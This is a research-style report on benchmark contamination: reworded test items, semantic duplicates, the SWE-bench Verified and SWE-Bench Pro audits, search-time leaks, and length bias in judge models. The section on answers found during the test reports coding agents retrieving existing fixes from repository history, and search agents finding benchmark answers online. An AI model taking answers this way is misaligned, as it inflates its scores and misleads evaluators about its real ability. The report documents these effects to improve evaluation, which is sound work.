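When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems that their small models had memorized, the gain from the leak disappeared. New wording affects larger models much less. A reworded test item in their training data can raise the score almost as much as an exact copy, and n-gram filters usually miss reworded items.

### Training on reworded and translated items

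Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword test items. They ran a filter on each new version and asked for another if the filter found a match. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she eats three for breakfast. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and she has three as her "morning meal". The numbers and the answer stay the same, but a filter that looks for shared runs of ten words finds no match.

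They then trained models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded items and tested them on the originals:

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These scores roughly matched or exceeded GPT-4's at the time. Training on translated test items also raised scores. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on the English MMLU after training on a Chinese version. CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, which requires Python, rose to 48.2% after training on the problems in C and to 67.1% after training on versions in five languages.

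The experiment shows what is possible in an extreme case, where the Llama models trained on a reworded copy of the whole MMLU test set 16 times. Because the team held no items back, the results can't show whether the models had memorized answers or become better at such questions in general.

Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions mixed with leaked test items, each repeated three times, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the general instructions alone. On MMLU, the leak raised accuracy from 45% to 89% on the leaked items and from 43% to 88% on reworded versions of them. Accuracy on other MMLU questions rose only from 41% to 48%, so most of the gain on both the leaked and the reworded items came from memorizing particular questions.

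On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy by contrast rose from 27% to 86% even on questions that had not leaked. TruthfulQA's questions are all similar traps, so a model may be able to learn from some of them how to answer the rest. This is less likely with MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects and have little in common.

Yang and colleagues also tested ways of detecting reworded items. For each of three MMLU subjects, they made 100 pairs consisting of an item and its rewording, and 100 pairs of unrelated items. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 if it flags exactly the right pairs and 0 if it finds none of them. The ten-word filter scored 0 on every set of reworded or translated items. Comparing embeddings worked in some subjects but not in others. One embedding model scored 0.99 on reworded algebra questions but close to 0 on translated ones, and another scored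 0.11 on reworded history questions. Questions resemble each other much more in some subjects than in others, so no single similarity cut-off suits every subject.

Their own method uses embeddings only to find the training texts most similar to a test item, then asks GPT-4 whether each one is a rewording of that item. It scored at least 0.94 in every test. Unrelated pairs are easy to reject, though, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag a text that merely resembles a test item.

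This method detected rewordings of 18.9% of HumanEval's items in a small sample of The Stack, a large collection of public code. CodeAlpaca, a dataset written by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval's items. The MATH benchmark's official training set contained rewordings of 1.6% of the benchmark's test set. For example, one test problem is to count the three-digit multiples of 11, and a training problem is to count the three-digit numbers divisible by 11.

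It isn't always clear what should count as contamination. One of the HumanEval items in CodeAlpaca is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, a common exercise in beginners' programming courses. GSM8K's training and test sets also contain pairs of problems that differ only in names and numbers, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether training on such a problem counts.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

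Spiesberger and colleagues count more than rewordings as semantic duplicates, including more general tasks whose solution also solves the test item. They searched Olmo 3's data for duplicates of items from four benchmarks: MBPP, a set of 468 problems from CodeForces, 1,000 logic-grid puzzles called ZebraLogic, and 250 murder mysteries from a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. For the two coding benchmarks the search went as follows:

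1. They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data.
2. For each test item, they ranked the texts in each of five training datasets by cosine similarity to it.
3. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the item with the 100 most similar texts from each dataset and decided which were duplicates.
4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that the first judge had flagged.

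Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Many of the MBPP matches are unsurprising. One item is a function for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is the same formula in C. Another is a function that checks whether two lists share an element, and the matching exercise is to list the shared elements.

Ordinary paraphrases made up only 10% of the CodeForces duplicates and 19% of the MBPP ones. The largest group (63% and 43%, respectively) was different problems solved by the same algorithm. These are also the most debatable duplicates, because the judge has to decide how much two solutions have in common.

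Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. They searched only a small part of the pretraining data. In a check against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs where the training problem was the more general one, and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

Even a low rate of false matches can inflate the share of items with at least one duplicate. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs and checked 100 texts per item, it would find at least one false duplicate for 63% of the items (1 − 0.99^100). The second judge should have removed many such errors. The MBPP result is also less vulnerable to this problem because checking only the closest match found a duplicate for 90% of the items. For CodeForces, checking only the closest match found one for just 28%, so the 75.9% figure depends much more on the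 judges' accuracy.

The search found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries, but it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that training stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are probably why. Olmo's developers have since corrected the error.

### What the filters removed

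The next table shows the share of confirmed duplicates that each filter removed in tests by Spiesberger and colleagues. Two of the filters work only on code, and the CodeForces texts are mostly prose.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule (13 shared words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
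| MinHash with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detector of copied code | – | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, cut-off 0.8 | – | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The rates are higher for CodeForces probably because 15% of its duplicates repeated the test item almost word for word, compared with 2% for MBPP.

Olmo 3's data had already been filtered once, and Yang and colleagues kept only rewordings that a filter had missed. Neither study therefore measures the share of equivalent test items that a filter would remove from raw web text.

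Most developers still describe only filters of this kind. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the reports on nine models and found that only the one on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning, and it doesn't explain how the filter works. Smaller datasets allow more thorough checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items, using exact matches, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. That is about five million possible pairs, far fewer than a search of pretraining data would involve.

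### Gains on seen, unseen and related items

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to find out how semantic duplicates affect benchmark scores. They split each benchmark in half and trained the model on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items of both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. If scores improve on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the gain shallow generalization.

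They made the duplicates in a different way for each benchmark. MuSR's creators publish the facts behind each mystery, so a program could write a new story around the same facts, or around facts changed in ways that don't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they shuffled the clues, replaced categories (colours with shapes, for example) and paraphrased the text. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote different Python solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent, with some of the variants left out:

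| Benchmark (control) | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, most changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Shuffled, replaced and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
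| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Only MuSR shows the full pattern, with the model's score rising by about 20 points on both halves while its score on the control, TrueDetective, stayed flat. The control is weak evidence, however, because the model did little better than guessing on it and may not have been able to show a gain.

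The equal gains on the two halves also suggest that the model learned how to solve this kind of mystery and didn't just memorize the solutions. It apparently learned the method from the worked answers, since the fine-tuned model reached only 81% to 83% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them. New mysteries unrelated to any test item might have helped just as much, but the experiment didn't include them. Training on the texts in Olmo's data closest to MuSR barely changed the score, but this doesn't answer the question because even those texts were very different from the mysteries.

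Semantic duplicates did not clearly raise the score on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily changed ones lowered it by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the changed puzzles and their worked answers differed too much from the test. ZebraLogic is also poorly suited to this experiment because the model had already trained on about half of it.

The MBPP result doesn't fit the definition of shallow generalization, because the control score rose by almost 12 points, more than the MBPP score did. Practice on short Python exercises seems to have helped with other short Python exercises. The seven-point gain on unseen MBPP items is also uncertain, since each score has a standard error of more than three points.

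### A more realistic dose

Spiesberger and colleagues then repeated the MuSR experiment with fewer duplicates in a larger training set. They based the number on MBPP. About 40% of the texts sampled from the most similar 0.1% had been duplicates, and 0.4 × 0.001 gives 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's post-training data, replacing 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries was:

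| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The semantic duplicates therefore added 10 to 11 points on items that had not leaked and 13 to 17 points on items that had. The gain depends on when training stops. After five passes, it was 13 points for Qwen3.5, 5 for Qwen3 and zero for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 showed a gap later, partly because the model trained on clean data got worse.

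It is harder to say whether the dose of duplicates is realistic. Spiesberger and colleagues took it from a benchmark of elementary exercises that programmers write all the time and applied it to mysteries that had no duplicates in Olmo's data. They found only a few duplicates per problem for CodeForces, so a realistic dose for a benchmark like that would presumably be much lower. Duplicates also made up 5% of the training examples, because all 125 mysteries leaked at once.

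The researchers note that fine-tuning may not reflect what happens in pretraining, where the datasets are far larger. They also expect closed training datasets to contain more duplicates than Olmo's, because many developers now use models to rewrite training text on a large scale. They warn against using their results to dismiss recent progress. In their view, semantic duplicates make benchmark gains harder to interpret, and those gains may be partly shallow but are not an illusion.

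### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In 2026, reworded test items got into the training data of Soofi S by mistake. A consortium of German research institutes and companies trained this open German and English model, which has 30 billion parameters, with government funding. Its developers, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), first included its GPQA Diamond results in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, then withdrew them in a revised report in July.

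The leak came from QA-base, a dataset of reworded practice questions in both languages. The developers had built it from the training questions of 25 benchmarks, and it made up about 0.05% of the data for a late stage of pretraining. But GPQA has no training questions. Its creators published the whole test as a single file, which Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, labels "train" by default. The program that assembled QA-base relied on this label, so it included the test. Three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, leaked in the same way, though the developers had not reported scores on them.

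They had followed the model's benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the stage that included the leaked questions. Over the same period HumanEval, which was not among the four, rose by 18.3 points. Some of the gain on GPQA Diamond may therefore be real, but nobody can say how much without retraining the model on clean data. People outside the project discovered the leak shortly after the release by reading the published dataset, so the same mistake in a closed dataset could easily have gone unnoticed.

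Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their averages for all models and published a corrected dataset. Their software now selects data from a list based on each benchmark's original publication, which deals with the cause. They also screen the final training data for n-grams from their test items. This check is sensible for exact copies, but it would probably have missed most of QA-base's paraphrases and German translations.

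### Training on the test task

QA-base would have raised concerns even without the mistake, since it was meant to give the model practice on benchmark-style questions. The developers note that Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 were also trained on data derived from benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. The term covers any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data or choosing the mixture of texts that gives the best benchmark scores. They don't consider it misconduct, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

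They tested 56 models that had been through pretraining only, and compared those from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers' reports had begun to mention such practices. A newer model may be better simply because its developers used more computing power, so they fitted

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N,

where A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing and C is the computing power used in pretraining. Below the threshold c, models do no better than guessing, and α is the rate at which accuracy rises above it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computing power. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

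As a remedy, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data before testing, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. In a further check, they gave the practice data to only some copies of the older models. Those copies led the others by 9 and 22 points, but the leads disappeared once the others received the same training.

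A test with two other benchmarks makes it less likely that leaked MMLU questions produced the original lead. In the usual versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the model's answer is the one it assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead on either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same items in MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models had a large lead. A model that had memorized the items should have had an advantage in both versions, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

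Giving models equal practice before a test has its own problems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks, the same model can score very differently depending on which dataset it practises on. The practice questions may also fit the test badly. For example, those for MMLU focus on reading comprehension, while MMLU mostly tests knowledge. The paper proposes a version of this method that uses reinforcement learning and needs no training set. Both versions require training the model, which outsiders often can't do with commercial systems.

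### Is practice on common tasks a problem?

Developers can reply that the purpose of training is to prepare a model for the tasks people will give it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that does this openly, scoring web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and training a model on the highest-scoring tenth of the text. A programmer who wants short Python functions benefits from a model that has seen thousands of them, even if some were equivalent to MBPP items.

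Spiesberger and colleagues accept as valid the objection that how well models handle unfamiliar tasks may matter little if developers can bring every common task into the training data. They answer that developers should then state that the test no longer measures performance on new kinds of problem. They also doubt that even excellent performance on variations of familiar problems would be equivalent to the ability to solve new kinds.

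The reply is convincing when the benchmark consists of work that users actually want done. It is much weaker for a benchmark like MuSR, because hardly anyone needs a model to solve invented murder mysteries. The mysteries are meant to measure general reasoning, and a model that has practised on them can improve its score without reasoning any better elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each score alongside a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already does clearly better than guessing. If a new model improves only on the first, the gain may come from practice on that kind of question.

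## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: two coding benchmarks abandoned in 2026

SWE-bench tests models on real programming work from popular open-source projects, whose code AI developers also want as training data. Two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, became standard measures of progress in AI coding. Between February and July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for both after finding that they contained leaked items and many tests that rejected correct solutions.

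### From a GitHub issue to a test item

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Someone who finds a bug in a project, or wants a new feature, describes it there in an issue. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and turned some of them into tasks:

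1. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also added or changed tests.
2. They ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept the pull request only if at least one test failed before and passed after.
3. They gave the model the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.
4. They applied the model's changes and ran the hidden tests, along with older tests that check whether the rest of the project still works. The model solves the task only if all of them pass.

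This left 2,294 tasks, of which the best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

Every task was public before the benchmark existed, because each was built from an issue that someone had already fixed on GitHub. Jimenez and colleagues compared models' scores on tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. But the scores were so low that a leak could easily have gone unnoticed. Even when they told Claude 2 which files to edit, it solved only 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones.

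The first problem to attract attention was unfair tests, which made scores too low. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in which a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had chosen while discussing the fix, which the model never saw. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one of them found a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

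GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The Verified tasks were somewhat easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the unfair tests had probably lowered the original scores. OpenAI already warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

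- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task didn't ask for. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
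- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% covers only a selection of hard tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 that the engineers did not review. In an earlier paper, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) put the error rate lower, between 5% and 10%, after checking 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved.

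OpenAI also tested how much models from three developers could recall of the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each task, then had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. One judge model rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced a fix or the text of a task. Gemini did so from a task's ID alone and included the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted word for word a comment that one fix had deleted.

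These examples prove that some tasks had leaked, but OpenAI doesn't report how many each model recalled. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for a different group of models. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% is better evidence of a leak, because the 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might be able to guess if it knows the project well. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

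### When a model remembers what the tests require

Faulty tests lower the score of a model that works only from the task description. They lower the score less for a model that remembers the original fix, because it may also remember the details that the tests demand.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

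This interaction makes some leaks much more harmful than others. In the formula f·(p_m − p_g), a flawed task has a p_g close to zero, because a model without the leak almost always fails it. A model that solves 90% of the 418 tasks without known flaws and none of the 82 flawed ones scores 75.2%. If it has memorized the fixes for half of the flawed tasks, it solves 41 more and scores 83.4%. Memorizing the fixes for 41 ordinary tasks instead would add less than one point, because the model would have solved 90% of them anyway. When the best models are only a few points apart, their order may depend on which of them has memorized more of the flawed tasks.

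The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but GPT-5.2's score was not necessarily 6.2 points too high, because a model can sometimes guess a required name from a project's conventions. The `edit_only` case is also debatable, because the model seems to have drawn on Django's release notes, which a human expert might know too. Knowing a popular framework is useful to anyone who works with it, but a score that reflects this knowledge is misleading when readers take it as a forecast of how the model will do on private code.

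### Disguising the projects

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much models depend on familiarity with the projects by disguising them. Their software renamed files, functions and classes, reordered definitions, rewrote code near the bug without changing its behavior, and reworded the issue. They checked that the reordered and rewritten versions still had the original bug and otherwise worked as before.

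| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is the largest partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. They also tested each change separately on the other three models. New names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most two. The models took many more steps on the disguised projects. For the two models the team analysed in detail, over 80% of the extra steps went into finding the relevant code.

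New names could also lower scores by making a project harder to understand. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks from after its release, and it scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. This suggests that the new names added little difficulty, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the model's successes had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small. The drops in the table may therefore combine memory of particular fixes, general familiarity with the projects and some added difficulty.

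### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had designed it at the data company Scale AI to resist leakage. Its 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which set conditions on how others may reuse the code. Deng and colleagues expected these conditions to discourage AI developers from training on the code. They kept another 858 tasks secret and took 276 more from the private code of startups. To make the tests fairer, they gave each task a list of requirements, including, where necessary, the names that the code must use to pass.

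OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise probably comes from looser test conditions. The 23.3% matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, under a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits but 41.8% in their main results, where they mention no cost limit. The best model in those results scored 43.6%, which is probably a fairer starting point.

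The software that lets a model read and edit files also affects its score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with one such program and 52.1% with another.

OpenAI then audited the public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspect, and two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents examined the code and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to July 8, 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

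Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tests checked too little and passed unfinished solutions, which makes scores too high. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents that reviewed them did so in 4.1%.

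The figures also imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the lower count, only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of those it solved were broken. Tests that check too little could account for about 30 of these. The model must have passed at least 26 others despite overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or found the answer during the test.

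In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

### Why the gap between the two benchmarks doesn't measure leakage

In 2025, leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified but, under the cost limit, only about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro. It is tempting to attribute the gap to leaked items in the older benchmark. VentureBeat drew a similar conclusion from another pair of benchmarks, when Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, the newer set of programming tasks mentioned earlier. But SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro differ in several ways:

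| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fixes | One or two lines in 161 of 500 tasks | 107 lines in 4 files on average |
| Languages | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Tasks that OpenAI judged faulty | At least 16% | 27% or 34% of public tasks |
| Signs of memorization | Complete fixes | Fewer cases, no complete fix |

The difference in difficulty alone could produce a large gap in scores. Brand and Denain report that about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, whereas Deng and colleagues deliberately left small fixes out of SWE-Bench Pro.

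Faulty tests can widen the gap further. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements they had added to the tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, with no change in leakage. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, though the model also had less information to work with.

Even with the requirements in place, the tests in SWE-Bench Pro seem to reject more good solutions than they accept bad ones. Datacurve, the startup behind DeepSWE, used a language model to review attempts by ten models at 30 of the tasks, VentureBeat reports. The tests were wrong about a third of the time, rejecting correct solutions in 24% of cases and accepting wrong ones in 8.5%. If both figures are shares of all attempts, as their sum suggests, the tests made the average score about 15 points too low. Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result, but OpenAI's audit also found that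 many tests were too strict.

The earlier excess-drop formula for GSM1k could in principle separate leakage from difficulty. It requires a comparable model that has not seen the older benchmark, but OpenAI found signs of leakage in every model it examined with its memory test. The newer benchmark would also have to be free of leakage, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorization to a SWE-Bench Pro score in April 2026.

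A comparison within SWE-Bench Pro is more informative, because the startups' code was never public. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, and GPT-5 at high effort solved 25.9% and 15.7%. These gaps of about 5 and 10 points are far smaller than the almost 50 points between the two benchmarks. Harder code in the private projects or different limits on the runs could still explain them. The 858 secret tasks would allow a better test, since Deng and colleagues chose them to resemble the public ones, but the paper gives no scores for them.

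### Answers found during the test

An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a command line or a web browser, may also find the answer during the test. SWE-Bench Pro originally gave agents a copy of each project with its full history, including the fix. Datacurve's audit, as VentureBeat describes it, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. Those attempts made up about 25% and 18% of the two models' successes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this, so the flaw affected comparisons between models as well as their absolute scores.

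Datacurve reviewed only about 90 attempts per model, but others noticed the same problem. CAIS found agents using existing fixes, so it hid the history and blocked access to GitHub in its test environment. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in mid-June for this reason, according to The Decoder. Evaluators can repair this kind of leak without retraining the model. DeepSWE, for example, leaves out the later history, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says its agents have no internet access.

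Agents that search the web can also find answers to ordinary test questions. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested search agents on three benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark and its answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell. Leaks on about 3% of questions can add at most about three points to a score, but blocking one website doesn't remove copies elsewhere.

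Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks across the whole web, using six sets of medical questions. They report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where its searches found no links associated with benchmarks or exams (20.8%). With so few questions, the difference could be chance. The same comparison on MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, would imply that leakage lowered the score by three points.

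The evidence from MedMCQA is stronger when the comparison uses answers that the agent found. The agent opened a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions and got over 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. The inflation is a little under three points by the formula f·(p_m − p_g). The true figure may be higher, because an agent probably searches longer on hard questions and so finds more leaked answers to questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

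## How judge models were found to favour longer answers, from 2023

In 2023 evaluators began using judge models for much of their comparison of open-ended answers, and they soon noticed that these models tend to pick the longer answer.

### Padded lists and the first automatic rankings

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using models as judges. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time.

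"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) also tested whether padding an answer could make a judge model prefer it. GPT-4 reworded the numbered list in each of 23 answers without adding information, and the new list was placed in front of the old one. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in only two. All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical.

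GPT-4's good result came from only 23 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. Repeating a list is also a crude way to pad an answer. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested ordinary answers instead. They had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, though, so this experiment could not establish a bias.

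AlpacaEval, a public chatbot ranking that started in 2023, had a judge model compare each chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, and ranked the chatbots by win rate. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* that GPT-4's preference for longer answers gave wordy models an advantage in such rankings.

The advantage can be large even if length only matters in close cases. Suppose two models are equally good, and the judge cannot clearly distinguish the quality of their answers on 40% of the prompts. If it picks the wordier model in 70% of those cases and splits the other 60% of prompts evenly, the wordier model wins 58% of all comparisons, which gives it a Bradley-Terry lead of about 0.32 in log-odds.

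### Three ways to measure length bias

The simplest measure is the share of decided pairs in which the longer answer wins. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports this share for news summaries. This measure needs no human labels, but it cannot prove a bias on its own.

A second measure uses human choices as the reference and asks whether the judge makes more errors when the better answer is the shorter one. Saito and colleagues defined it as

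length bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer).

A judge that errs equally often in both cases scores 0, and a judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428 and GPT-4 0.328 on a dataset of human choices between pairs of conversations with an AI assistant. By this measure, GPT-4 also favoured longer answers, despite its good result on the padded lists.

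The third measure compares how often the judge and people choose the longer answer from the same pairs. If people choose it 60% of the time and the judge 65%, the judge has an excess preference of five percentage points. This comparison doesn't show whether the people themselves have a length bias.

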